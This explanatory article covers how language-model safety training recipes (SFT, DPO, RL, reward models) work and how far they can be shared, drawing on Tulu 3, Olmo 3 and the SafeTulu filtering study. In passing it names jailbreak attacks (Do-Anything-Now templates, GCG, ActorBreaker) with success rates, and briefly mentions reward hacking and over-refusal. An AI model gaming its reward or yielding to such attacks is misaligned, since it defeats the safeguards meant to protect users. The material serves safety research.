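# Sharing safety training recipes for AI models: how they depend on proprietary data, reward models and infrastructure

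## How language models are trained to be safe, and what a recipe consists of

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Its developer first trains it on a very large amount of text, which gives it most of its knowledge, and then trains it on far less material to make it behave as an assistant. This second phase, post-training, includes safety training, which teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, answer harmless ones and follow the developer's stated rules. A recipe is everything another group would need to repeat the training, from the prompts and example answers to the code and the order of the stages. Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the developers of the most complex models have not released full details of their recipes. These developers give commercial, legal and security reasons. How well those reasons hold up depends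 on what a recipe contains and how closely each part is tied to things a developer would want to keep private anyway.

### Two requests on their way through training

Safety training has to teach a model to tell harmful requests from harmless ones that look similar. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tests this with 250 harmless prompts worded like harmful ones, and 200 harmful counterparts made by small edits. One pair contrasts "kill a Python process", which means stopping a running program, with "kill a person". A model should give the command for the first and refuse to help with the second.

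A model can fail by handling unsafe requests badly or by refusing harmless ones. Llama 2, a 2023 model from Meta, fully refused 38% of the harmless XSTest prompts when it ran with its original system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation). Models have improved a great deal since then, but safety training still aims to reduce both kinds of failure. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its model GPT-6 Astra reports gains both in handling unsafe requests safely and in avoiding needless refusals. Test sets have also become harder, and *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) adds 580 single prompts and a set of longer conversations.

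Before post-training, the developer has a base model, which completes text and does not follow instructions (*From Tokens To Agents*, 2026). A question might therefore draw an answer, another question or forum chatter. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) tested the 7-billion-parameter base version of Olmo 3, a fully open model, on a collection of harmful requests called SORRY-Bench. It counted 39.0% of the model's answers as unsafe. Many of the other 61% were probably just useless.

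The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developer gathers prompts with good responses and trains the model to imitate them, by minimizing

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the $t$-th token (word or word fragment) of the example response, and $\pi_\theta$ is the model with adjustable parameters $\theta$. The loss is small when the model gives high probability to each token in the example response. The training set would pair the question about killing a person with a refusal and the Python question with the right command. If it contained only pairs like the first, the model could learn to refuse prompts that contain the word "kill". Röttger and colleagues suspected that this kind of over-sensitivity to single words caused the refusals they found.

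SFT gives the model only examples of what to say. Preference optimization also shows it what to avoid, using pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) describes one way to produce these pairs. The model being trained answers each harmful prompt three times, with some randomness. If it refuses at least once and complies at least once, a refusal becomes the chosen response and an unsafe answer becomes the rejected one. The model also answers benign prompts so that the data does not consist only of refusals.

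Such pairs can train a reward model, which gives any response a numerical score $r_\phi(x,y)$. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, a recipe published in full, state the objective as a quantity to maximize; with the sign reversed it is the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_c) - r_\phi(x,y_r)\big)\big],$$

where $y_c$ is the chosen response, $y_r$ the rejected one, and $\mathbb{E}$ an average over the dataset. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, which one can read as the probability that the chosen response would win a comparison. If the refusal and the unsafe answer get equal scores, that probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. A refusal that leads by two points brings the loss down to 0.13, and one that trails by two points pushes it up to 2.13. Only the difference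 counts, so a reward model ranks responses to a prompt without fixing what any score means in itself.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and adjusts the language model on the pairs themselves:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)}\big[\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_c) - s_\theta(x,y_r)\big)\big], \qquad s_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

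The loss has the same form as before, but $s_\theta$ replaces the reward model's score. Here $s_\theta$ is a fixed number $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio between the response's probability under the current model and its probability under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model from the start of the stage. The loss falls when the refusal gains probability relative to the unsafe answer, compared with the frozen copy, so it can fall even while the unsafe answer remains more probable. Something like this seems to have happened to *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a small Brazilian-Portuguese model. One attempt used the correct DPO formula and fitted the training pairs almost perfectly, but the model then refused none of 16 harmful requests it had not seen. The developers attribute this to the small dataset and the model's strong habit of complying.

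In the reinforcement learning (RL) stage the model writes its own responses, a reward model or another grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big).$$

The first term is the average reward. The second subtracts a penalty for drifting from the starting model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to every response and grows as those probabilities diverge. The smaller $\beta$ is, the further the model can move from its starting point to increase its reward. Developers include the penalty because the reward is only a proxy for what they want. As *Suan* (2026) notes, it guards against reward hacking (high scores for responses that are not in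 fact good) and against deterioration in the model's language. DPO is derived from the same objective. At the optimum, the reward of a response equals $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and that term cancels when one subtracts the rejected response's reward from the chosen response's.

None of these formulas contains anything about safety, which comes entirely from the data and the reward. Ordinary preferences are not enough, because users can prefer a harmful answer, as *Suan* also points out. One remedy, Safe-RLHF, trains a second model to estimate the harm in a response and uses it to constrain the first. Latif and colleagues use a rubric instead. A grader model marks responses from 1 to 5, for helpfulness on benign prompts and for harmful assistance on harmful ones, and a formula converts the marks into a reward between 0 and 1. Under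 their formula, a full answer to the Python question gets 1 and a refusal gets 0. A refusal to the question about killing a person gets 1 if the model's visible reasoning was also harmless, but 0.75 if the reasoning contained a complete method. A model that refused everything would average about 0.5 on an even mix of the two kinds of prompt. The weights, three quarters for the answer and one quarter for the reasoning, were a choice, and a recipe contains many such choices.

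Real recipes are also longer than this sequence. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the model that set the early pattern, in three steps: SFT, training a reward model, then RL. By 2026, according to Lambert, leading models went through many rounds of training. Some developers now train separate specialist models and merge their skills into one model. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, drew on nine such specialists.

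### The ingredients

Laid out as a list, a safety training recipe needs the following.

- Prompts: harmful requests, harmless lookalikes, jailbreaks, and a larger stock of ordinary requests so that the model stays useful. They come from users, paid workers or other models.
- Responses to those prompts, written by people or generated by a model.
- Preference labels, which mark the better response in each pair. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 mentions workers on outside data platforms who do "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing".
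- A reward model, or a rubric together with a grader model that applies it.
- A written policy that fixes where refusal begins. Anthropic calls its own a constitution. (In RL papers "policy" usually means the model being trained, which is a different thing.)
- A helpful-only model, trained to follow instructions without any safety training. It shows what the model could do if its safeguards failed. Anthropic used one to measure whether Claude Opus 5 could run an influence campaign on its own, a task that the fully trained version refused. It can also supply the unsafe answers that preference pairs need.
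- Training code, with its settings: learning rates, the value of $\beta$, the proportions of the data mixture, the order of stages.
- A computing setup. RL asks for far more of it than SFT or DPO, because the model has to generate responses throughout training.
- An evaluation set of harmful and harmless prompts kept out of the training data.

### Levels of disclosure

Several published scales rate how open a model is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) arranges release options from fully closed models to those with freely usable weights, data and code. *The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) sorts models into three classes by which of 17 components the developer releases. It separates completeness (which components are available) from openness (whether the licences let others use them freely), because the word "open" often covers both. These scales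 rate the whole model, so a separate scale with six levels is more useful for the safety recipe alone.

| Level | What becomes public | What an outsider can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The idea | The name or aim of a technique | Learn that the approach exists |
| 2. The method with results | How the technique works and how well it did | Rebuild it with other data and models |
| 3. The written policy | The rules that training aims at | Check the model against them, or write new prompts and labels from them |
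| 4. The data | Prompts, responses and preference labels | Look for gaps, or train another model on the same examples |
| 5. The reward model | The trained scorer, or the rubric and its grader | Score new responses by the developer's own standard |
| 6. The full code and logs | Scripts, settings and records of the runs | Repeat the training and find where results diverge |

A developer can skip levels. Anthropic publishes its constitution, which is level 3, but the system card for its September 2026 models covers post-training in one sentence, which says that the process was rigorous and aimed at the constitution's values. OpenAI's overview of GPT-6 Astra stays at level 1 on alignment training. It reports improvements ranging from the composition of the pre-training data to the grading of responses in RL, but describes neither. In the summary of training content that European law requires,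 OpenAI describes the private datasets it obtained from third parties as "spanning a diverse set of domains and contexts".

Large companies typically disclose little about how they build their models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, including whether outsiders could replicate the data from its description and whether the training code is available. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training data and computing power were among the subjects companies disclosed least about. Part of that fall may be because the 2025 edition changed many indicators and added companies. But scores within the 2025 edition are comparable, and they show that downloadable weights are a poor guide to how much else a company discloses. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential developers of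 open-weight models, averaged 30, while IBM scored 95.

### Two senses of entanglement

A developer may stop at a low level because the next ingredient is entangled with something else. An ingredient is entangled when publishing it reveals, or using it requires, something that the developer withholds for other reasons. A set of refusal prompts that contains nothing private and would serve any model equally well is not entangled, even if the developer has a motive for keeping it secret.

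The definition combines two separate conditions. One is exposure, which means that publishing an ingredient reveals something. For example, a file of preference pairs built from customers' chats discloses what those customers wrote. Exposure is also a concern between states. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) lists, among the risks of joint safety research, that it could expose sensitive information about strategic technology or advance a rival's capabilities. These harms are possible, but whether a given ingredient causes them depends on what a reader could learn from it. A developer can often avoid exposure by removing the revealing part or publishing a substitute.

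Dependence means that the recipient has an ingredient but cannot get the same result because they lack the original base model, the reward model or the computing cluster. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) provides some experimental evidence of this. It applied identical SFT and DPO to models that differed only in the final part of their pretraining, and the models then refused at different rates. A group that received those post-training datasets in full but started from another base model could not count on getting the original refusal behaviour. Redaction does not solve this problem, so the developer has to release more or the recipient has to accept a weaker copy. Running the training without the missing piece shows how much weaker the copy is.

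Part of a recipe can reveal a lot if shared without being hard for others to use, and vice versa. Customers' chats expose a great deal, yet any competent team could train on them. Code written for a cluster of several thousand chips might reveal very little but be useless to a university laboratory with eight chips.

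## Tulu 3: a recipe published in full

In November 2024 the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit, published the Tulu 3 family of models and the recipe used to train them. It trained Meta's Llama 3.1 base models with SFT, DPO and a short RL stage. Ai2 calls training data the most important piece of fine-tuning but "often the element with the least transparency". Lambert and colleagues noted that none of the 50 models then at the top of Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, had publicly available post-training data.

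The release reaches level 6 of the scale above. It includes the prompts, responses and preference pairs, the training scripts and settings, the model after each stage, and an account of failed experiments. It lacks several ingredients from the earlier list because Ai2 did not use them. The recipe has no written policy comparable to Anthropic's constitution and no rubric for harm. The RL stage rewards the model only for solving mathematics problems correctly and following verifiable instructions. Ai2 trained and released a reward model, but used it to initialize an auxiliary network that the RL algorithm needs, never to score safety. Tulu 3 is therefore an example of full disclosure for a fairly simple kind of safety training, most of which happens in the SFT stage.

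### The safety data

The SFT data contains 939,344 prompts with responses. Three safety datasets supply 110,983 of them, or about 12%.

- CoCoNot (10,983 prompts) covers requests that a model should not simply go along with. Some are unsafe. Others leave out necessary information, have no determinate answer, ask for something the model cannot do, or treat it as a person.
- WildJailbreak (50,000 prompts) contains direct requests and jailbreaks, with harmful and harmless examples of both.
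- WildGuardMix (50,000 prompts) combines synthetic requests with messages from real users and prompts written by annotators.

Ai2 kept existing responses written by people or leading models. Where a weaker model had written the responses, as in WildGuardMix, Ai2 generated new ones with OpenAI's GPT-4o. It also removed responses that contained information about models or their developers, since Tulu 3 might otherwise have learned to identify itself as an OpenAI product. What Tulu 3 refuses therefore depends partly on GPT-4o, and so on the private training that taught GPT-4o what to refuse.

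To limit needless refusals, CoCoNot includes contrastive prompts, which a model should answer even though they resemble requests it should decline, like the question about killing a Python process. WildJailbreak's harmless jailbreak-style prompts serve the same purpose for elaborate role-play and hypothetical framings. Lambert and colleagues report that contrastive prompts helped prevent over-refusal, though they give no figures for a model trained without them. After SFT, the 8-billion-parameter (8B) model handled 90.4% of XSTest prompts correctly, slightly below the 92.7% for Meta's assistant version of the same base model.

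### Removing the test questions

Data from real conversations often contains public test questions, and if a model has trained on a test, its score will overstate its ability. To find overlaps, Lambert and colleagues compared training and test prompts by runs of eight consecutive tokens. They counted a test prompt as overlapping if more than half of its tokens fell within runs shared with a single training prompt. If a dataset overlapped with more than 2% of the prompts in any test, they removed either the matching examples or the whole dataset.

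The overlap was largest for jailbreaks. Do-Anything-Now, one of the safety tests, attaches well-known jailbreak templates to harmful requests. WildChat, a collection of conversations that users agreed to share, overlapped with 54.0% of this test, and WildGuardMix with 39.7%. LMSYS-Chat-1M, another large set of real conversations, overlapped with 90.3%, so Ai2 left it out. Users probably paste into chatbots the same templates that researchers collect into tests. Ai2 removed only small parts of the datasets it kept: 5.4% of the WildChat examples, 1.1% of WildGuardMix and 0.7% of WildJailbreak.

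This method misses paraphrases. The team also tried matching prompts by meaning, but could not reliably tell a reworded test question from a different question on the same topic. A larger weakness is that Tulu 3 has no unseen safety test. For every other skill, the developers set aside tests and did not look at the results while choosing data and settings. These tests mattered for instruction following, where the final 8B model scored 82.4 on the familiar test and 24.3 on a new one with different constraints. Meta's model dropped about as far, so the new test was also much harder. The safety scores below are probably somewhat too high, because safety had no such check and two of the six safety tests come from the same projects as WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix.

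### What happens without the safety data

Because the data comes in labelled subsets, Ai2 could remove one subset at a time, retrain the 8B model and see what changed. The safety column in the table averages six tests. The other columns measure chat quality (AlpacaEval, the rate at which a judge prefers the model's answers to GPT-4 Turbo's), general knowledge (MMLU), school mathematics (GSM8K), programming (HumanEval) and instruction following (IFEval).

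| SFT data | Safety | AlpacaEval | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full mix | 93.1 | 12.4 | 62.1 | 76.2 | 86.2 | 72.8 |
| Without safety data | 74.7 | 12.4 | 62.0 | 76.9 | 84.5 | 71.0 |
| Without WildChat | 95.2 | 7.5 | 61.0 | 75.8 | 85.3 | 70.1 |
| Without synthetic "persona" data | 93.9 | 13.5 | 62.4 | 76.8 | 84.5 | 53.6 |
| Without mathematics data | 93.5 | 12.0 | 62.2 | 64.1 | 86.0 | 70.6 |

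Removing the safety data lowered the safety average by 18.4 points and left most other scores roughly unchanged. Lambert and colleagues conclude that the safety data is "generally orthogonal" to the rest, meaning that it affects little besides safety. The average across all eleven non-safety tests fell by about 0.6 points without the safety data, so if anything, the data helped slightly. Five runs of the full mix with different random seeds had overall averages between 59.8 and 60.1, so the drop is small but may be more than chance.

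If safety data can be added or removed without disturbing the rest of the model, a developer could publish it as a separate file that reveals little about how the model learned to program or write well. The file would also have some value to others. Without the safety data, Tulu 3 was about as safe on these tests as Meta's assistant model, which scored 75.2.

The table also suggests that data for other skills may well affect safety, even though safety data seems to have little effect on other skills. Removing WildChat raised the safety score by 2.1 points and lowered the AlpacaEval score from 12.4 to 7.5. WildChat contributes 100,000 conversations in which a model mostly does what the user asks, which may be why it improves chat and weakens refusal. Removing the persona data (synthetic tasks that a model wrote from the viewpoint of invented people) or the mathematics data also raised safety,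 but these gains are small enough to be noise.

The safety average also penalizes over-refusal only lightly. Four of the six tests count only refusals as correct, while XSTest and the WildJailbreak test also include harmless prompts. By a rough calculation, a model that refused everything would score above 80. Tulu 3's XSTest result shows that it did not refuse everything, but a change of a few points in the average could reflect a general shift towards refusing.

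### The preference stage

Ai2 used models to produce almost all of the response pairs for DPO. For each prompt, the team collected answers from four models drawn at random from a pool that included 22 outside models, from small open-weight ones such as Falcon 7B to GPT-4o. For some prompts, one of the answers came from Tulu 3's own SFT version, because including the current model's answers in the pairs gave better results. GPT-4o then rated every answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. The answer with the highest mean rating became the chosen response, and a random lower-scoring one became the rejected response. The final mix for the 8B model had 271,409 pairs.

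None of the four ratings measures harm. Suppose GPT-4o rates a refusal of a harmful request 1 for helpfulness, 1 for instruction following and 5 for each of the other two, and rates a compliant answer 4 on all four. The refusal's mean is 3 and the compliant answer's is 4, so DPO would train the model towards the compliant answer. GPT-4o might well rate the refusal higher, but nothing in the scoring requires it to. This matters in practice because the prompts that Ai2 reused for preference pairs included up to 63,695 from the safety datasets.

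Safety fell at this stage, with the 8B model's safety average going from 93.1 after SFT to 87.2 after DPO and 85.5 after RL. Its Do-Anything-Now score fell from 88.3 to 69.7 and then 62.0. Over the same stages, its AlpacaEval score rose from 12.4 to 34.5 and its XSTest score improved from 90.4 to 93.3, so part of the change was a reduction in needless refusals. The 70B model's safety average also fell, by about six points. These losses do not prove that the rating scheme was at fault, because the RL stage, which used no such ratings, lowered safety a little further. Ai2 chose its preference mix mainly by average performance across all skills, and safety was only one of them.

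### What the openness rested on

Anyone can download the Tulu 3 recipe, but Ai2 could not have produced it alone. It builds on Meta's Llama models, which Meta had already paid to pretrain on data it had not released. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote many of the responses and judged the preference pairs, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote solutions to the synthetic Python problems. The recipe was fully disclosed, but it still depended on Meta's pretraining data and on OpenAI and Anthropic models, none of which outsiders could inspect.

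Ai2 tested substitutes for GPT-4o as the judge by training models on preference labels from five different judges, using the same 10,000 prompts and sets of responses. The average score was 57.3 with GPT-4o and 57.2 with Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B, and the safety scores were 62.7 and 62.8. An open-weight judge would have done about as well, but Ai2 picked GPT-4o because it was convenient, cheap and fast. There was no such comparison for GPT-4o as a writer of refusals, so it is still unknown how much of Tulu 3's safety came from GPT-4o's style and judgment.

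Ai2 later replaced the Llama base with its own model, OLMo 2. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting whether a text was in a model's training data, describes how OLMo 2 followed the Tulu 3 recipe with permissively licensed sources and kept the three safety subsets at their original sizes. It also notes that the OLMo 2 paper lists 939,104 prompts, while the downloadable file contains 939,344. The difference of 240 matches the number of entries Ai2 wrote by hand to teach the model fixed answers, so the OLMo 2 paper's count probably leaves them out. Outsiders can find and explain an error like this only if the file is public.

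*Olmo 3* (2025) describes the next generation, which has a new collection of post-training data called Dolci. The SFT data for the standard assistant model starts from 100,000 examples of an updated OLMo 2 mix, and Ai2 replaced answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with answers from GPT-4.1. Ai2's recipe no longer depends on Meta, but it still uses some data generated by OpenAI's models.

Outsiders can also rerun these recipes. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) applied Ai2's published commands for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 to a range of base models, using the same 866,138 SFT examples and 378,301 preference pairs for each. Ai2 had built those pairs partly from its own SFT model's answers, so every other model was trained on other models' mistakes and successes. As the title indicates, models with identical training can still differ in which jailbreaks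 work on them. Even a full recipe therefore reproduces a general level of safety more reliably than particular strengths and weaknesses.

### Testing the separation with SafeTulu

Ai2's ablation removed only the data labelled as safety data, so it could not show whether some of the other 828,361 examples were making the model less safe. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, looked for such examples and published SafeTulu, a filtered version of the dataset.

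Reddy and colleagues describe a 2024 finding by Qi and colleagues that further training on ordinary instruction data, such as Alpaca and Dolly, could weaken a model's safeguards. A study by He and colleagues then traced much of the effect to a small part of the data. Training on just 100 harmless examples, chosen by their method, raised the attack success rate to over 70%, compared with 13% for 100 random examples. The chosen examples were disproportionately lists, bullet points and mathematics questions. A possible explanation is that training on such data teaches a model to answer at once in the requested format, and the model may then do the same with requests it should refuse.

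A content filter cannot find these examples, because their content is fine. Gradient attribution looks at what an example does to the model. The gradient $g(z)$ of the loss on an example $z$ gives the direction in parameter space in which that loss rises fastest, and training moves the parameters a small step $\eta$ the other way. For a small step, the effect on the loss of some other text $t$ is approximately

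$$L(t;\,\theta - \eta\, g(z)) - L(t;\,\theta) \approx -\eta\; g(t)\cdot g(z).$$

Let $t$ be an unsafe answer to a harmful request. If the product $g(t)\cdot g(z)$ is positive, a training step on $z$ lowers the loss on $t$, so the model becomes more likely to give that answer. This can happen even if $z$ is an arithmetic problem.

The difficulty is size. A gradient has as many entries as the model has parameters, and Tulu 3 has almost a million examples. Reddy and colleagues used a small model, Qwen 3 0.6B, and computed gradients only for its last four blocks of layers. For each layer they compressed the gradient to a grid of 32 by 32 numbers with a random projection, which roughly preserves products like the one above. They then approximated the grid by two lists of 32 numbers, $u$ and $v$, so that 64 numbers replaced 1,024. The similarity of a training example and an unsafe answer is then

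$$s(z,t) = \sum_{\ell} \big(u_\ell(t)\cdot u_\ell(z)\big)\,\big(v_\ell(t)\cdot v_\ell(z)\big),$$

with the sum running over the layers. Processing the whole dataset took about an hour on eight H100 chips. The unsafe answers were 43,469 responses from SafeRLHF, a public dataset, which the researchers grouped into clusters. They scored each Tulu 3 example against the clusters and removed the top 20%, or roughly 188,000 examples.

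They then trained four models on the remaining data and attacked them with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an automated method that uses a model's weights to search for a string of characters that makes the model comply. For comparison, they also tried removing either a random 20% of the data or the 20% that a language model judged least safe based on its content. The table gives attack success rates in percent, averaged over three training runs.

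| Model | Full Tulu 3 | Random removal | Content judge | SafeTulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.67 | 52.00 | 47.33 | 37.00 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.00 | 40.00 | 39.00 | 30.33 |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.33 | 48.00 | 46.33 | 41.33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7 | 9.7 | 8.7 | 7.0 |

Reddy and colleagues report a reduction of up to 22%, a relative figure for Qwen, whose rate fell by 10.67 percentage points. The gains were smaller against ActorBreaker, an attack that leads a model towards a harmful answer over several innocent-looking turns. Under this attack, Qwen's rate fell from 43.0% to 36.3% and the 8B Llama's from 41.7% to 37.7%. Most capability scores stayed close to the baseline. Over-refusal also changed little, so the models did not become safer simply by refusing more of everything.

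The comparison with the content judge is weaker than it looks. The judge scored examples from 0 to 5, and the researchers broke ties at random. When it removed 20% of the data, it took between 15.4% and 15.7% of nearly every mathematics, science and coding subset, as one would expect if almost all of those examples had the same low score and were chosen by chance. If so, a large part of what it removed was effectively a random sample. When the judge removed only 10% of the data, the success rate on the 1B Llama fell to 35.0%, close to the 33.7% for gradient filtering when it removed the same share. Gradient filtering pulled ahead at 20%, where it could still identify examples worth removing. At 40%, it no longer had an advantage over the full dataset, with a rate of 39.0% against the original 38.0%.

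### What the filter removed

The filter for harmful influence removed about 40,000 safety examples (39.4% of WildJailbreak and 41.0% of WildGuardMix), and the models still resisted attacks better. We would expect the filter to keep these examples if safety data were fully separate from other data. Perhaps much of the removed safety data did little against this kind of attack, or losing it may have done some damage that removing other examples more than made up for. Filtering only the non-safety subsets would help to decide between these explanations, and Reddy and colleagues have released a tool that anyone can use to build such a version.

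Among the other examples, the filter's removals followed some odd patterns. In one mathematics set, where a model solves problems by running Python code, the filter removed examples containing an error message 1.71 times as often as the average for that set. It removed simple requests to write a Python function 1.74 times as often as average, but problems involving calculus only half as often. It also tended to remove arithmetic word problems and keep problems written in algebra. Reddy and colleagues suggest that direct answers may reinforce a general habit of immediate compliance, but they call these patterns "suggestive rather than established". They have not yet tested the effect of removing a single type of example.

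There is also evidence that deleting data based on such scores does not work reliably. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used influence functions, a related method, to rank training examples for the 7B version of OLMo 2 by their effect on safety refusals. Deleting the examples ranked most harmful to refusal should have made the model refuse more, but its refusal rate on harmful WildJailbreak prompts fell from 79.2% to 78.4%, and its HarmBench score, another measure of refusal, fell from 84.1% to 82.5%. Doubling the weight of the highest-ranked examples was no more reliable.

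Keeping the influential prompts and replacing their responses with refusals did work. When Luo and colleagues did this for the examples ranked as most helpful, refusal on the WildJailbreak prompts rose to 88.0%. But the model's XSTest score fell from 51.6% to 25.2%, which indicates a large increase in over-refusal. The experiments differ enough that both sets of results could be right. Luo and colleagues changed 2.5% of the data, while SafeTulu removed 20%, and they tested with fixed prompts, while GCG searches for a new attack on each model. SafeTulu is still the better evidence that ordinary data can weaken safety at this scale, but it relies mainly on small models and one family of scores.

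Together with Ai2's own ablation, these results suggest that safety data can be partly separated from the rest of a training recipe. A developer could publish its safety examples without revealing much about its other data, and another group could add them to its own training mix with little loss of general ability. The resulting model would not necessarily be as safe as the developer's, though, because its safety would also depend on the conversations, code and mathematics in the rest of the mix, which a company has the strongest commercial reasons to keep private.

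All of this work needed the individual training examples. With only the weights, an outsider can attack a model but cannot remove a tenth of its training data and retrain it. Published data also lets researchers isolate the effect of their own additions. To test a new multilingual safety dataset, *How I Aligned Your Model* took general instructions from Dolci and first removed every example derived from WildGuardMix and every reply that opened with a refusal. Without this filtering, the test could not have separated the new dataset's effect on safety from that of Ai2's data. A closed laboratory can run the same experiments on its own data, but outsiders could not check the results.

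## What later open recipes disclosed and held back

Tulu 3 was a research project built on Meta's base models. Since then, Ai2 has published the whole of Olmo 3, from pretraining data to training logs, NVIDIA has published recipes for its Nemotron models, and Amazon has published one for a model called Rufus-Air. These recipes involve much more training than Tulu 3, but safety makes up a smaller share of it. Most of the named safety prompts come from existing public datasets, and the companies disclose less about how they decided what a good response to those prompts was.

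### Reused prompts, new responses

For *Olmo 3*, Ai2 reused the three safety datasets from Tulu 3. The SFT data for the 7B Think model, which writes out its reasoning before answering, contains 89,642 of these prompts, about 4% of the mix, compared with 12% in Tulu 3. The number of safety prompts fell by a fifth, while the rest of the data grew to 2.6 times its earlier size, mostly through added mathematics and code.

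A reasoning model needs examples of reasoning, so Ai2 had DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, write a reasoning trace and an answer for each safety prompt. Some of Tulu 3's refusals had come from GPT-4o, so Ai2 was replacing one outside developer's judgment about what to refuse with another's. It then filtered the SFT data, removing traces with too many Chinese characters or with "Chinese political values". That filter addresses one visible sign of DeepSeek's policy, but differences in which questions R1 refuses, for example about drugs or weapons, would be much harder to spot.

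Ai2 also tested how safety data affects other skills by adding up to 100,000 safety examples to 100,000 reasoning examples. The chat score rose from 19.0 to 33.0, and a coding score fell from 35.4 to 31.7. Multilingual data and ordinary conversations had similar effects, probably because the starting mix contained almost no conversation. So although the side effects appear larger than in Tulu 3, they are weak evidence about the effects of safety data in particular.

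According to *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA used different prompts, the core of which came from four named collections: Nemotron Content Safety v2, Gretel Safety Alignment v1, Harmful Tasks and Red-Team-2K. NVIDIA also added synthetic prompts designed to provoke needless refusals, demographic bias or the copying of protected text, and widened its range of jailbreaks. The resulting blend makes up about 45,000 of the more than 7 million examples in the SFT set.

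Some recipes use far less safety data. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses just 4,000 safety examples, taken from an earlier Nemotron model. Based on the dataset sizes it reports, that is fewer than one example in 5,000. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) lists six categories of SFT data, none of which is safety. Developers evidently disagree about how much safety data a model needs, and the published results offer little evidence either way, since the main results tables for Nemotron 3 Super, Nemotron-Cascade 2 and Rufus-Air contain no safety benchmark.

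### Safety at each stage of Olmo 3

Ai2 released the finished Olmo 3 models and every intermediate checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training, so outsiders can measure how safety changed during training. Latif and colleagues tested twelve 7B checkpoints on SORRY-Bench and on a second collection of hazardous requests, AILuminate. Each checkpoint answered every prompt once, and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the answers. The table gives the percentage of answers judged unsafe for Think and for the Instruct model, which answers directly.

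| Checkpoint | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0 | 35.4 |
| Instruct after SFT | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| Instruct, final | 3.9 | 9.8 |
| Think after SFT | 8.9 | 13.8 |
| Think, final | 7.6 | 15.3 |

SFT accounts for nearly all the improvement. DPO then made both models less safe. RL recovered some of the loss on SORRY-Bench, but the final Instruct model gave unsafe answers on AILuminate about twice as often as it had after SFT. Tulu 3 was also safest after SFT.

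Latif and colleagues caution that the table's comparison of Think and Instruct cannot isolate the effect of reasoning on safety, because the two branches also differ in their training data and objectives. Think, for instance, learned its refusals from DeepSeek R1 and might have done better with another teacher. Their test of Qwen3 is cleaner, because users can switch that model's reasoning on or off without changing its weights. Switching it on raised the unsafe rate at all four sizes, from 31.7% to 40.8% for the 1.7B model but only from 18.3% to 20.0% for the 8B model. Reasoning may well explain part of the gap between Think and Instruct, but probably not all of it.

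The drop in safety at the DPO stage is harder to explain. Of the 200,000 prompts in Think's preference data, 11,881 come from the safety datasets. Qwen3 32B wrote every chosen response and the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B wrote every rejected one, because Ai2 wanted a consistent difference in quality. As in Tulu 3, this method doesn't check which response is safer, so some pairs may favour the unsafe one.

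Such pairs should be in the minority, though. In tests by Latif and colleagues, the 0.6B Qwen3 model gave unsafe answers 52.8% of the time with reasoning on. Suppose that the 32B model gives unsafe answers about 20% of the time, like the 8B model, and that its failures are independent of the 0.6B model's. Then about 42% of harmful prompts would produce a pair that favours the safer response, and only 9% a pair that favours the unsafe one. On this rough estimate, the safety pairs should have helped, so the harm would have come from the other 94% of the data.

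In Ai2's own tests, however, the safety average for the 7B Think model rose from 65.8 after SFT to 67.7 after DPO and 70.7 after RL. In Tulu 3, this average included tests of over-refusal. If it still does, the score could have risen because the model refused fewer harmless requests, even if it also answered more harmful ones.

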